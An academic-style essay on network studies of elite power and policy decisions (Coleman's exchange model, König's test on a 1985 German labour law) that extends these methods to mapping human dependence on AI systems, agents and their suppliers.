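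In *Kollektive Entscheidungsfindung im Politikfeld 'Arbeit'*, a 1992 article on German labour policy, Thomas König says that few empirical studies examine whether the structure of an elite affects what it decides. The exceptions he names are Laumann and Pappi's book, Galaskiewicz's work on Towertown and the second Altneustadt study.

### Coleman's market for control

To forecast a result, a researcher needs a rule for predicting the winner from a list of people and their interests. The sociologist James Coleman proposed one in *The Mathematics of Collective Action* (1973). His exchange model treats a system of decisions as a market in which actors trade control over decisions they care little about for control over those they care about more. For example, a councillor who cares about a new school but not about a car park can vote for a colleague's car park in return for the colleague's vote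 on the school.

The model starts from two tables. One contains each actor's interest in each issue, and an actor's interests add up to 1. The other contains each actor's control over each issue, and the control over an issue also adds up to 1. Here is a small example:

| Actor | Interest in issue 1 | Interest in issue 2 | Control of issue 1 | Control of issue 2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
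| B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

An actor is powerful if it controls valuable issues, and an issue is valuable if powerful actors care about it:

power of an actor = Σ (value of each issue × the actor's control of it)

value of an issue = Σ (power of each actor × the actor's interest in it)

Each definition uses the other, but the equations still have a solution, much as Bonacich's did when every actor's centrality depended on everyone else's. If p stands for power and v for value, the example gives

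v₁ = 0.8p(A) + 0.4p(B)

v₂ = 0.2p(A) + 0.6p(B)

p(A) = 0.25v₁ + 0.5v₂

Powers add up to 1, so p(B) is 1 − p(A). Substituting this gives v₁ = 0.4 + 0.4p(A) and v₂ = 0.6 − 0.4p(A), and the third equation becomes p(A) = 0.4 − 0.1p(A). A's power is therefore 0.4/1.1, or about 0.36, and B's is about 0.64. Issue 1 is worth about 0.55 and issue 2 about 0.45.

Coleman then assumed that actors spend their power in proportion to their interests. A spends 80% of its 0.36 on issue 1, which buys 0.29/0.55, or 53%, of the control over it. The other shares follow in the same way:

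| | Before trading | After trading |
|---|---:|---:|
| A's control of issue 1 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| B's control of issue 1 | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| A's control of issue 2 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| B's control of issue 2 | 0.50 | 0.84 |

So far the model includes how much A and B care about each issue, but to forecast a result, the researcher also has to add which side each is on. If A is for issue 1 and B is against it, A has slightly more control over the issue after trading, although B began with three times as much as A. Under Coleman's decision rule, an actor's probability of winning equals its share of control. If A and B disagree on both issues, trading raises A's average chance of winning, weighted by how much it cares about each issue, from 0.30 to 0.46, and B's from 0.60 to 0.69, which is why they trade.

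The assumption about spending is questionable because, at the same prices, A could raise its average chance from 0.46 to 0.53 by putting everything into issue 1 and buying two thirds of the control. A calculating actor would do this, so the model is a better fit for people who hedge than for people who maximize. König points out that a simple majority rule adds another problem, because it would give actors a reason to behave strategically, which the model leaves out.

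The power scores can be useful even if nobody trades. In a chapter of Marin and Mayntz's *Policy Networks* (1991), Pappi and the sociologist David Knoke distinguish the full reading of the scores, in which actors trade, from a minimal one, in which the researcher only has to assume that actors know whom they depend on. In the example, B controls 70% of what A cares about and A controls 40% of what B cares about, so the ratio of B's power to A's is 7 to 4. This extends Emerson's idea of dependence to a whole system.

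### Trying the model on town leaders

Peter Marsden and Laumann applied the model to a community elite in 1977, and Pappi and Peter Kappelhoff applied it to the leaders in the second Altneustadt study in 1984. Pappi and Knoke call both applications successful, and König says the same of the second. But Pappi was judging his own work, and König had been a research assistant on Pappi and Knoke's project. It is also hard to assess how successful the applications were without a count of right and wrong forecasts, especially since a town makes few large decisions in the period one survey covers.

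Pappi recalls that the second study recorded organizations, and the posts leaders held in them, more precisely than the first. This matters for the exchange model because posts are a source of control. If a party chair also sits on the board of the savings bank and the researcher misses the board seat, the model will underestimate what the chair has to trade.

Coleman's original model contains no ties between actors, a more basic limitation for anyone interested in networks. Any two actors can trade, whether they are old friends or have never spoken. Pappi made this perfect market his null hypothesis. His alternative was that leaders trade influence mainly inside the coalitions that appear in the general power structure.

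In the example, the decision could distinguish between the two models because the likely winner depends on whether A and B can trade. If they belong to hostile parties that refuse to deal with each other, A's control of issue 1 stays at 0.25 and A probably loses, whereas A has a slight lead if they can trade. On many other issues the same side would win with or without trading, so a correct forecast would not show whether ties matter. Researchers should therefore report for how many of their decisions the two models predict different outcomes, which may be far fewer than the total. Marsden's 1983 version of the model allows actors to trade only where the network connects them.

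In his earlier modification, from 1981, ties to others instead change what an actor cares about. If A persuades B to take more interest in issue 1, so that B's interests become 0.6 and 0.4, A's power falls from 0.36 to 0.33. This happens because A's main asset was its control of half of issue 2, which is now worth less. B also competes harder for issue 1, and A ends up with 40% of the control over it instead of 53%, losing its lead if B is still on the other side.

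Marsden explored his modification using artificial data rather than real decisions. He found that its effects on the system depended on how interests were distributed across the influence network and how centralized that network was. In town studies, if discussion changes what leaders want, the interests recorded in an interview may be out of date by the time of the vote.

### Energy, health and labour policy

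National governments make more decisions than towns and document them better, which is one reason to test the method there. In *The Organizational State* (1987), Laumann and Knoke studied American energy and health policy and treated agencies, companies and associations as the actors. With Kim, they extended Coleman's model so that private organizations could put resources behind a decision, partly by passing on information.

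König reports that the model correctly forecast all eight energy decisions tested. Coin tosses would do this about once in 256 attempts. The result is impressive, but coin tosses may be too weak a comparison. If three quarters of such proposals usually pass, someone who always predicted success would get all eight right about one time in ten. The model's forecasts for health decisions were poor. Organizations that mobilized other people's resources won less often than it predicted.

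König also objects to two parts of how the team tested the model. The team estimated control partly from the actors' interests and power, a step the team itself called tautological. It also recorded only whether a proposal passed, so a bill that passes after its opponents have removed the main clause counts as a victory for its supporters.

Counting the organizations on each side of a decision does not reliably predict the outcome, so it can't replace a model. In another chapter of Marin and Mayntz's collection, Laumann and John Heinz, with two colleagues, examine 20 decisions in each of four American policy fields: agriculture, energy, health and labour. They interviewed informants from 316 organizations, then a sample of their Washington representatives, who said which decisions their organization had taken part in and on which side. When Congress passed a tax on oil companies' windfall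 profits in March 1980, nine of the sampled organizations supported it and 25 opposed it. When a budget act ended two federal job programmes in July 1981, seven supported the change and 17 opposed it. The smaller side won both times, presumably because it had the votes in Congress.

The same data allow a check on whether opponents in one dispute are opponents in the next. Each field has 190 pairs of decisions. The researchers calculated whether the organizations active in both decisions of a pair lined up in a similar way:

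| Policy field | Pairs with a statistically significant relation | Share of 190 pairs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Agriculture | 15 | 7.9% |
| Energy | 20 | 10.5% |
| Health | 17 | 8.9% |
| Labour | 79 | 41.6% |

Chance alone would produce about 5%. Only labour policy had lasting camps like those Laumann and Pappi found in Altneustadt's informal ties. In the other three fields, a map of who opposed whom last year would do little to predict this year's decisions. But the sides may have been less fluid than the low figures suggest. The average organization took part in only four or five of the 20 decisions, so a typical pair of decisions had only a handful of organizations in common. With so few cases, even fairly consistent opponents could fail the significance test.

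Laumann and Heinz's team also drew smallest space pictures, in which organizations that took the same sides are close together. The middle of each picture contained law firms, consultants and some trade associations, while the most active advocates were at the edge. Organizations farther from the middle tended to take part in more decisions, with correlations between 0.79 and 0.89. A researcher who treated the central organizations as the influential ones would therefore have picked those that seldom took a side.

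These pictures show only positions taken, so they can't show whether anyone passed messages between the camps. Heinz, Laumann and their colleagues studied this in *The Hollow Core* (1993), using contacts among Washington lobbyists. They found that lobbyists dealt mostly with others on their own side and that the middle of the network was empty, with no central broker connecting the opposing groups.

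This finding casts doubt on the idea of a single market. If a farm lobby and an environmental group have no contact and no go-between, it is hard to see how they could trade. Members of Congress might make the deals instead, since both groups talk to them. Still, the lack of a broker among lobbyists means that a researcher shouldn't expect every network to have someone at the centre who gets their way.

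Pappi and Knoke's own chapter compares labour policy in the United States and West Germany. They asked each organization how strongly it was interested in each part of the field, such as working conditions or collective bargaining. To measure control, they asked which organizations were especially influential in the part the respondent knew best. Their analysis covers 111 American organizations and nine policy areas, and 124 German organizations and 12 policy areas.

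In the model, American organizations would have to trade 58% of the valued control to satisfy their interests as well as possible, compared with 39% for German organizations and 31% in the example of A and B. German organizations apparently already had more of the control over the matters they cared about. In Germany, the main employers' federation and the main trade union federation had the most power, just ahead of the labour ministry. In the United States, the party groups in Congress had far more power than anyone else.

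A general reputation for influence can mislead about power in a particular policy field. In the United States, the Chamber of Commerce and the National Association of Manufacturers had the best general reputations among the business associations, but in the model they had below-average power over labour policy. Pappi and Knoke suggest that business was concentrating on other fields, such as tax, while unions had good access to a Democratic Congress.

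Pappi and Knoke applied the model to broad areas of policy, not to particular decisions, and left open whether the organizations traded at all. Their measure of control is also based on reputation, though it is more specific than usual, so it can't independently check reputations.

Knoke, Pappi, Jeffrey Broadbent and Yutaka Tsujinaka added Japan to the comparison in a 1996 book. By then, Pappi and his colleagues were using a model in which laws depend on the access that affected groups have to the people who decide. They measured access by the flows of information that both sender and receiver had confirmed, a stricter rule than in Towertown, where one report was enough.

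### Eighteen disputes over one law

König's test is the most detailed in this line of work. It concerns the Employment Promotion Act of 1985, through which the West German government wanted to make the labour market more flexible. The bill changed 33 articles and paragraphs, and a parliamentary committee spent 15 meetings and a public hearing on it.

König first identified 18 disputes in the written statements that organizations had submitted for the hearing. He treated the points each organization raised as its interests. The statements have a clear advantage over interviews because the organizations wrote them before they knew who would win.

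He then divided control of the bill among the parties in proportion to their committee seats, since only committee members could vote: 17 of 35 for the Christian Democrats and their Bavarian sister party, 14 for the Social Democrats, and two each for the Free Democrats and the Greens. He passed these shares on to the organizations from which each party's committee members received information. An organization without a vote could therefore have some control over the bill, but only through its ties to committee members. This makes the network central to the forecast, which it is not in Coleman's original model.

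König calculated how control would change hands, then subtracted the opponents' share of control from the supporters'. If the result was positive, he predicted that the proposal would succeed. He forecast nine successes and nine failures, and counted 16 of the 18 forecasts as correct. Guessing by coin toss would get at least 16 right less than once in a thousand attempts.

Three of the proposals should be left out of the score. Their result was exactly +1, which means that no organization with any control opposed them, so any sensible method would have forecast their success. Without them, 13 of 15 forecasts were correct. Guessing by coin flip would do at least that well about four times in a thousand. Both errors were proposals that König expected to fail but that largely went through. One of them, a longer maximum period for hiring out temporary workers, had the second most negative forecast.

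The government's main aim was to allow longer fixed-term contracts. This was the most valuable of the 18 disputes in the model, which forecast success by a margin of only 0.018, with supporters holding roughly 51% of the control and opponents 49%. The proposal succeeded, so König could count the forecast as correct. But under Coleman's decision rule, a margin this small means that success and failure were about equally likely.

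Judging the results also took some interpretation. One dispute was over whether to ban employers from treating part-time and full-time staff differently. The act banned this except for objective reasons, which it did not define. König decided this loose exception made unequal treatment legal, and counted the ban as a failure, as the model had forecast. Another reader might have called it a success. König's close reading is better than recording only whether the bill passed, but someone who didn't know the forecasts should have made these judgements.

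Timing is a bigger problem, because König's map of information ties comes from interviews with 126 organizations between October 1988 and February 1989, more than three years after parliament passed the act. This may not matter if the ties had changed little. But an organization that did well in 1985 could have gained better access to the committee as a result, and the later map would make its success look predictable. He also counted a tie even if only one side reported it, so organizations that exaggerated their access would have gained control in the model.

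We don't know how much of the forecasts' success comes from the network. The governing parties had 19 of the 35 votes, enough to pass anything they agreed on. König replaced the parties' seat shares with several other measures of voting power and found no important change in the forecasts. A more informative comparison would keep the votes and remove the information ties, which would show whether the ties improve the forecasts.

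Even so, this is stronger evidence than a match between position and reputation. The committee changed a bill that the government could have passed unchanged, and the model identified most of the changes. The model's estimates of who needed to bargain are also plausible. The main employers' federation would have had to trade only 27% of its power to satisfy its interests, compared with 69% for the main trade union federation.

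But all 18 disputes involve one law, one committee and one set of organizations, so they are not 18 independent tests. A mistake about the employers' access would affect many of the forecasts at once. König's result would be more convincing if the same method, with ties recorded beforehand, worked on several laws.

### Matters that never come to a vote

Each of these tests begins with a list of decisions. Bachrach and Baratz objected that power also works by keeping matters off such lists. They also complained that researchers had produced many case studies of local decisions without a general theory to connect them. Coleman's model is a candidate for that theory, but it does not answer their main objection, because its equations leave out any matter that nobody puts on the agenda.

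The model can even hide the fact that an issue is missing, because it requires each actor's interests in the listed issues to add up to 1. Pappi and Knoke's respondents rated their interest in each area from 0 to 5, and the researchers converted these ratings into shares. An organization that rated every area 5 therefore looks the same as one that rated every area 1, even though the second may care mostly about something the questionnaire left out.

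Suppose A cares most about smoke from a factory. B has complete control over the smoke, and nobody raises it as an issue. Half of A's interest and a fifth of B's are in the smoke, and the rest is divided between issues 1 and 2 as before. A's power would be about 0.27 if the researcher included the smoke, but it rises to 0.36 if the smoke is left out. The model overstates A's power because it omits the issue on which A most depends on B.

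Network researchers can partly answer this objection because they record ties separately from decisions. Their map can include an organization that many others depend on, even if it took no part in any dispute. If a factory owner never speaks at a hearing but employs half the council's members, a map of employment ties will show him even though a record of wins and losses won't. That gives the researcher a reason to ask what the council avoids discussing.

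Missing ties can also be informative. In König's model, an organization with no path to anyone on the committee has no control, however much it cares. A researcher could look for groups with a strong interest in some matter and no access to anyone who could raise it. The Altneustadt project surveyed both residents and leaders, and a researcher using a similar design could compare the problems residents name with the ones leaders discuss. If many residents near the factory complain about smoke and no leader mentions it, someone may have kept the issue off the agenda.

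It would still be only a candidate, because the leaders may think the town can do nothing about the smoke, or may not have heard about it. To show that power is responsible, the researcher needs evidence that someone tried to raise the matter and met an obstacle, or kept quiet for fear of the consequences. Silence out of fear is harder to show. As with the banker and the bypass, nobody has to say anything, so a survey of contacts could miss it.

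Documents can reveal proposals that disappear late in the process. Laumann and Heinz's team acknowledge that their data come mainly from the last stages, when only a few options are left. By then, an organization may support the least bad option because it expects to lose, so its recorded side no longer shows what it wanted. König used written statements, which go back a little further. One of his 18 disputes was about how often health insurers should pay for stays at a spa. Organizations argued about it at the hearing and the opponents of a change won. The subject doesn't appear in the act, so a researcher who read only the final law wouldn't know about the dispute.

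Knoke's (1993) review of the field, *Networks of Elite Structure and Decision Making*, describes how researchers combine reputations, positions and decisions to map the ties that shape political controversies. To study matters that never become controversies, researchers would also need to ask people what they had wanted to raise and why they didn't.

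## Drawing a map of dependence between people and AI systems

Governments, markets and cultures serve people's interests partly because they can't run without people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could change this. People steer these systems on purpose, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy. They also steer them without trying, because employers need workers, states need taxpayers, and armies need soldiers who might refuse an order. If AI systems can do this work more cheaply, firms and governments that replace people will outcompete those that don't. People could then lose influence gradually, without any AI system seizing it.

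Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and so need their citizens less. A government that lived mostly on taxes from AI companies might also need its citizens less. It might also replace lost wages with state payments, which would make citizens depend on it more. In Emerson's terms, both changes would shift power towards the state.

Kulveit and colleagues therefore want measures of human influence, such as the share of large corporate decisions that AI systems make. They also ask how to tell AI that extends people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence. A count of decisions can't distinguish the two, because it would be the same whether a manager who lets an AI system choose suppliers could take the job back tomorrow or has dismissed everyone who knew how to do it. A map of dependence would at least record that difference.

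Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in this forecast feedback only ever makes matters worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects conflict over AI to redirect or even reverse the trend, perhaps before very advanced systems exist, because people react to what they expect as well as to what has happened. This is a good objection to the forecast but a weaker one to worrying about dependence, since a strike has little force if nobody needs the strikers. Maps drawn every few years could provide some evidence on who is right. If opposition works, we would expect institutions to keep or rebuild their ability to manage without particular AI systems.

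### The nearest existing map

Nobody seems to have applied every step of the town method to people and AI systems yet, from listing them to comparing their positions with reputations or decisions. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) proposes but does not carry out one part of it, a chart of which AI systems feed into which of an organization's decisions and where people oversee them.

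The closest thing to a finished map is the one of the AI industry in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026). The researchers started from 36 developers of large general-purpose models and searched for news articles, press releases and company blogs from November 2022 to October 2026. They then used a language model to extract relationships, such as one company supplying or investing in another. After filtering, they had 4,520 organizations and 37,472 ties. They checked 50 of the extracted relationships by hand and fully confirmed 45. Four of the others had sources they could no longer check, and one had the wrong status. The extraction therefore seems fairly reliable, and the bigger question is what the public documents leave out, such as private deals.

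The ranking depends on the measure, as it did in the towns. Google has the most ties and the highest betweenness. OpenAI comes first on PageRank, which, like Bonacich's measure with a positive β, weights ties to well-placed actors more heavily. The chip designer NVIDIA can reach the most organizations in two steps. When Cen and colleagues ranked organizations by how far upstream they are in the flow of supplies, the chip manufacturer TSMC came first, and government buyers were near the bottom.

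A map drawn from news coverage also has some of the faults of one based on reputation. By Cen and colleagues' count, the best-connected 10% of companies hold 80% of the relationships between companies. But they count a relationship once for every month in which a document reports it, so a company that journalists write about constantly gets a larger share than a supplier with as many partners but little coverage.

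None of the five analyses by Cen and colleagues compares position with reputation or with who got their way in a decision. Their map contains only organizations, not people or AI systems. A researcher studying dependence inside a hospital or a city government would face several choices that Cen and colleagues didn't.

### What counts as one actor

When a hospital department uses an AI agent, the dot on the map could represent several things. The agent is software that gives a model tools and instructions, and the model is the trained system that produces the output. One company may have built the agent and another the model, and the department has usually adjusted the agent to its needs.

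*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents that were on the market by the end of 2025. Nearly all ran on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. One of the 30, from the business software company HubSpot, supports only OpenAI's models. HubSpot's customers build their own agents from its templates, so Staufer and colleagues describe the result as a joint product of the platform and the business that uses it. The platform can't foresee everything a business will do with its agent, and the business has no way to inspect the model.

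Suppose that a hospital has five departments, each with its own agent:

| Department | Agent | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency | A | M |
| Radiology | B | M |
| Pharmacy | C | M |
| Surgery | D | M |
| Billing | E | N |

If the researcher draws agents as dots, each dot is tied to one department and none stands out. If the dots are models, M is tied to four of the five departments. If the dots are developers and the same company developed M and N, that company is the only supplier and is tied to all five.

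All three maps are accurate, but they suit different questions. A bug in agent A's software affects only the emergency department, while an error in M may appear in four departments at once. The developer matters most for the question of who could use the hospital's dependence to get something. A developer also passes Pappi's test of being able to act as a single unit, because its managers can raise the price of a model or change what it will do. Four copies of M with different instructions and different patients don't obviously pass that test, even if they make the same mistakes.

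Choosing developers still leaves awkward cases. Cen and colleagues merged DeepMind, Alphabet and Gemini into Google for their analysis, which gives Google all of their partners. They published the data unmerged so that others could choose differently. A developer may also update a model without changing its name, so that one dot stands for a series of different systems.

### Which ties to record

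The case for mapping each kind of tie separately is at least as strong here as in Altneustadt, because asking an AI system for advice is very different from letting it act.

Reporters in Washington State used public records requests to obtain thousands of pages of conversations between city staff and ChatGPT. *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (Sanford, 2025) describes how an assistant to the mayor of Bellingham asked ChatGPT for a letter supporting a grant to the Lummi Nation. About half the sentences in the final letter fully or partly matched the output. In Everett, ChatGPT wrote the mayor's entire letter asking a congressman to co-sponsor a bill on police drones, from a three-sentence prompt. Another Everett employee asked ChatGPT for a speech, but the one the mayor gave was only vaguely similar to the output.

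In each case the researcher would record the same tie, a request for a draft, although very different amounts of the draft survived. Even where all of it survived, ChatGPT may have had little influence on what the city wanted. The prompt for the Lummi letter already asked for a letter of support, so the decision to support the grant came before the draft. Cascade PBS's *Bellingham city employee's AI use sparks investigation* reports that an employee asked ChatGPT to help "exclude" a vendor from a contract, which suggests that the employee already had that aim.

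Open questions leave more room for influence. An Everett employee uploaded a draft ordinance on tenant protections and asked which policy questions the city should consider. If the answer omitted an important question and nobody else raised it, ChatGPT would have helped keep it off the agenda. Bachrach and Baratz accused researchers of overlooking this sort of effect. A map should therefore at least distinguish requests for wording from requests for advice on what to do.

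Delegated tasks are different because the agent acts on other systems, and its access rights determine what it can do. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) draws a tie from one agent to another if the first can write to a file or database that the second can read. The first can then affect the second without sending it a message. For example, if the emergency department's agent enters a wrong allergy in a patient's record, the pharmacy's agent may act on it. When agents exchange messages, the paper treats the tie as running both ways, even if one only assigns work to the other, because the reply may contain text that changes what the agent that assigned it does.

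Access rights show only which agents could affect each other. If all five of the hospital's agents can read and write the patient record, a map of access rights has all 20 possible ties between them and a density of 1. To find out which agents do affect each other, the researcher needs records of which agents read what others wrote. Of the 30 agents in Staufer and colleagues' index, 20 supported a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data, and six supported one for exchanging messages with other agents. In an office that uses such agents, many ties may therefore run through shared tools and files rather than through conversation. Conversation between agents is easier to study on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) analyses.

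Payment is the easiest tie to document, but tracing payments can miss important actors. If a hospital pays the maker of an agent, and the maker pays the developer of the agent's model, the hospital has no payment tie to the developer. Payment is also a poor measure of who needs whom, since the hospital's fee may be trivial to a supplier with thousands of customers.

Approval and veto both run from people to agents, and a map that records only one of them can mislead. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, let it work without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions' experience did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. As users gained experience, they would therefore seem to withdraw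 on a map of approvals but to intervene more on a map of interruptions. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, which is plausible, although an interruption may also mean only that the agent was slow. The most important veto may be one that nobody has used, such as the head of surgery's power to stop an agent she has never stopped, and the logs would not show that she has it.

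### How far to follow the suppliers

The hospital's agents depend on companies that have probably never thought about this hospital. Under Pappi's rule for outside organizations, a developer that changes a model for all its customers at once would be outside the network boundary, like the ministry that sets one class size for every school, so the map would omit the dependence that Kulveit and colleagues worry about most.

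Researchers could instead follow ties outwards from the hospital, but such chains can be long. *Model Maps* (Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) traces what went into 15 families of models and records 2,778 dependencies of 13 kinds, some nine steps from the finished model. For instance, a developer may train a model on text that another model wrote, or use a second model to filter the training data. Faults can spread through these ties. The paper also reports, from Anthropic's documentation, that an early version of Claude 4 was accidentally trained on false statements generated by Claude 3, and then repeated them.

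To keep the work manageable, the researchers stopped tracing a chain when it reached a website, an online AI service or another general-purpose model. They accept other stopping rules as long as they are stated. Even with a clear rule, the maps depend on what developers publish. The map for OLMo 3, whose developer documents its training in unusual detail, has 681 components and 1,357 dependencies. A model from a more secretive developer could have at least as many suppliers but a much smaller map.

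Hong and colleagues also separate one-off dependencies from live ones, which suggests a better place to stop. A model that learned from another model's output last year will keep running if the other model disappears, but one that calls the other model every time someone asks a question won't. A researcher who wants to know what the hospital depends on today can therefore ignore the one-off ties, which removes most of the long ancestry, but has to keep them to find where a shared error came from.

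Following ties outwards also favours the starting points. Cen and colleagues warn that their coverage is best around the 36 developers they began with, and all 15 of the organizations with the most ties were on that starting list. These companies may well be the most connected in the industry, but the search couldn't easily have shown otherwise. TSMC, which was not on the list, came first only on the measure of who is upstream. In the hospital, a search that starts from the departments will find every department's suppliers but few of those suppliers' other customers. The researcher can compare the departments with each other, but shouldn't compare their number of ties with a developer's.

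### Logs, contracts, software records and interviews

Unlike interviews, logs don't rely on anyone's memory, but they exist only if someone keeps them. The reporters' requests produced conversations from nearly every department in Bellingham and Everett, but none from any elected official. Bellingham's mayor, Kim Lund, told them that she had used both ChatGPT and Claude in her role, but she hadn't been logged in, so the service had not saved her chats. Sanford learned of her use only through an interview. A map drawn from the logs would have shown no tie between the mayor and any AI system, and so, as in the towns, it would have missed one of the most central people.

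Contracts would have missed even more, because Everett paid for ChatGPT subscriptions for four employees while other staff used the free version. A contract can contain facts that no log does, such as how much notice the supplier must give before withdrawing the service, but it may not name the companies that the supplier relies on.

Software records, such as lists of permissions and of which program called which, are in principle more complete, but Staufer and colleagues found that 12 of the 30 agents they studied gave customers no way to monitor usage, or only a notice when they reached a limit. Six identified themselves to websites the same way an ordinary Chrome browser does, so someone using a website's records could easily mistake them for people.

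A model's developer has records from many customers but sees only the part of their work that uses its model. Anthropic sampled almost a million actions that agents took through its public service and had Claude classify them. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the actions, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. But Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which requests belonged to the same piece of work or see whether the customer checked the result later. It also had no data on agents that ran on other companies' models. A hospital's own records would be more useful for a map of that hospital.

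Interviews remain the best way to learn what people did with an AI system's answer and what they would do without it. The researcher could use software records to find out who had contact with what, then ask the people involved about the contacts that matter. The ties and the reputations would then come from different sources, unlike in Altneustadt.

### What would happen if someone cut the tie

These records mostly show use, so none of them measures dependence directly. According to a later report from Anthropic, people who use Claude Code spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. A programmer who spends that long with it but could switch to a rival product tomorrow doesn't depend much on Claude, but may depend heavily on having some coding agent. A surgeon who consults a system twice a year may have no substitute for it. To separate use from dependence, the researcher has to specify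 whether the tie is to this model, to this supplier, or to AI systems in general, and then ask what would happen if someone cut it.

For example, the city of Everett has told its staff to use Microsoft Copilot, and they now need an exemption to use tools such as ChatGPT. If work continues as before, the city evidently didn't depend on ChatGPT. But it may have changed its supplier and still depend on ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI. An April 2026 news report in Cen and colleagues' data describes Microsoft as using OpenAI's models in various products.

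Switching is harder if the old system holds something the new one lacks. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) applies Emerson's theory to assistants that remember a person's commitments and preferences. If users can't move this history to another provider, they lose it when they leave, so a rival with an equally good model is not an equal alternative. Switching can be hard even when the product allows it. Nine of the 30 agents in the index let customers choose among model providers, but a department that has spent a year adjusting its instructions to one model may find the others much worse at first.

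Researchers can look for signs of dependence in people's conversations with AI systems. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) grades people's reliance on the assistant at Claude.ai. At the lowest grade, AI is one resource among many and the person functions normally without it. At higher grades, the person has difficulty functioning without it and is distressed when it is unavailable. This is the right thing to measure, but a conversation is weak evidence of how someone would manage without the AI system.

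Removing an AI system gives stronger evidence of how much people depend on it. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) cites a study of endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, who had worked with AI assistance for 12 weeks. When they no longer had the AI, their detection rate for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, was 21% lower. If the assistance caused this decline, dependence can grow while the staff, equipment and contract stay the same, so an estimate of dependence made when the hospital bought the system would soon be out of date.

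The paper also uses a mathematical model to argue that people would keep most of their skill if they did 20% of their tasks without AI. Regular practice sounds sensible, but the 20% figure deserves little weight. Part of the model's data comes from a test that 38% of pilots failed. The paper treats this as a 38% loss of skill, but a pilot can fail after losing only a little skill.

People can also keep the right to cut a tie after they have lost the ability. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organization may have the legal authority and physical access to switch a system off, but no workable way to carry on without it. The paper's test is whether the organization could reverse the delegation in practice. That depends on whether it has kept a fallback system and people who know the work, and whether it has ever tried switching to them.

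In the invented hospital, suppose that the researcher has asked each department how long it would take to restore normal service without its model:

| Department | Model | Requests per day | Time to restore normal service |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Radiology | M | 900 | Under a day |
| Pharmacy | M | 400 | Under a day |
| Emergency | M | 150 | Six weeks |
| Surgery | M | 50 | Three months |
| Billing | N | 1,200 | One week |

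Radiology and pharmacy send M 1,300 of its 1,500 daily requests, or 87%. They are its most important ties on a map of use, but both can switch to another model within a day. If strong dependence means needing more than a day to switch, only emergency and surgery depend strongly on M, and its lead over N falls from four departments against one to two against one. If the cutoff is two weeks instead, billing's dependence on N no longer counts as strong, and only M has departments that depend strongly on it.

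The departments' answers also assume that each would lose M alone. If the developer withdraws M, all four lose it at the same time. If radiology and pharmacy both plan to switch to N, N would have to handle 2,500 requests a day instead of 1,200. If the hospital's only technical team needs most of a day to move one department, the other has to wait until the next day, and three departments depend strongly on M instead of two. The hospital could discover these problems by rehearsing the loss of M in all four departments at once, but not by asking them one at a time.

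## Testing whether position shows influence when AI systems take part

An office can often test its AI system's influence by switching the system off for some cases, changing its instructions or replacing the model, and seeing whether the results change. This comes close to measuring influence directly, and it wasn't possible in Altneustadt, where nobody could rerun a council vote without the mayor. Most researchers who have mapped networks of AI agents have not run such tests, but have calculated centrality and called the central agents influential.

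### Withholding advice at random

Suppose an official signs all 1,000 of a city's grant decisions in a year, and an AI system recommends whether to approve each one. A network map drawn from signatures would leave out the AI system. Every path from an applicant to the money would run through the official, so no one on the map would have a higher betweenness. If she signs whatever the AI system recommends, a reader of the map would mistake the system's influence for hers. A human adviser's influence can be mistaken for a mayor's in the same way, though rarely in 1,000 cases a year.

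To find out, the city withholds the recommendation in 100 cases chosen at random. The official approves 45 of these, compared with 540 of the other 900, or 60%. The gap is 15 percentage points, with a standard error of

√(0.45 × 0.55 / 100 + 0.60 × 0.40 / 900) = 0.052,

or about 5 points. Chance alone would rarely produce such a gap, and the true effect is probably between 5 and 25 points. Reverse causation, which made leaders' ties and reputations so hard to interpret, is not a problem here, because the approvals can't have affected which cases the city picked.

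The gap shows only the net effect of the advice. Suppose that the AI system makes a recommendation in all 1,000 cases, but the city hides 100 of them from the official. She always follows the recommendations she sees. The hidden ones are to approve 60 applications and reject 40. She approves 36 of the 60 and nine of the 40. She therefore disagrees with the system in 33 cases, rejecting 24 applications that it would have approved and approving nine that it would have rejected. The gap of 15 is the difference between 24 and nine, but the advice seems to change about a third of her decisions. If the two numbers had been equal, the approval rate would have been the same with and without the advice, and a city that compared only the rates would have missed the advice's influence.

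The test shows that the advice changes outcomes, but not whose aims it serves. The system may be carrying out the council's wishes, if the council wrote the criteria in its instructions and the official is stricter than the council wanted. Or the model may favour polished applications, which helps applicants who can pay a consultant. Either could explain the 15-point difference. The city could learn more by changing one thing at a time, such as the criteria or the model.

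The official in the test is also used to having advice. She may have learned what the system usually recommends from the other 900 cases, or lost some of her own skill, as the endoscopists in the earlier example apparently did. So the result is a better guide to what would happen if the advice stopped now than to what the city would have decided if it had never bought the system.

### The network on Moltbook

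Many of the maps of AI agent networks so far are of Moltbook, where only agents are supposed to post. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* covers its first week. A tie runs from one agent to another if the first commented on the second's post or replied to its comment. The network is sparse, with 22,021 agents and 209,504 ties (a density of 0.00043), but the average path is only 2.39 steps because a few hubs link the other agents. The most connected agent had 16,879 ties, while the median agent had five.

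Only about 13% of the interaction ties were reciprocated, compared with 76% of the information ties in Towertown.

The paper infers which agents are "influential" from their centrality, measured by PageRank. The top agent, eudaemon_0, received comments or replies from 1,244 others, but the paper doesn't test whether any of them did anything differently as a result.

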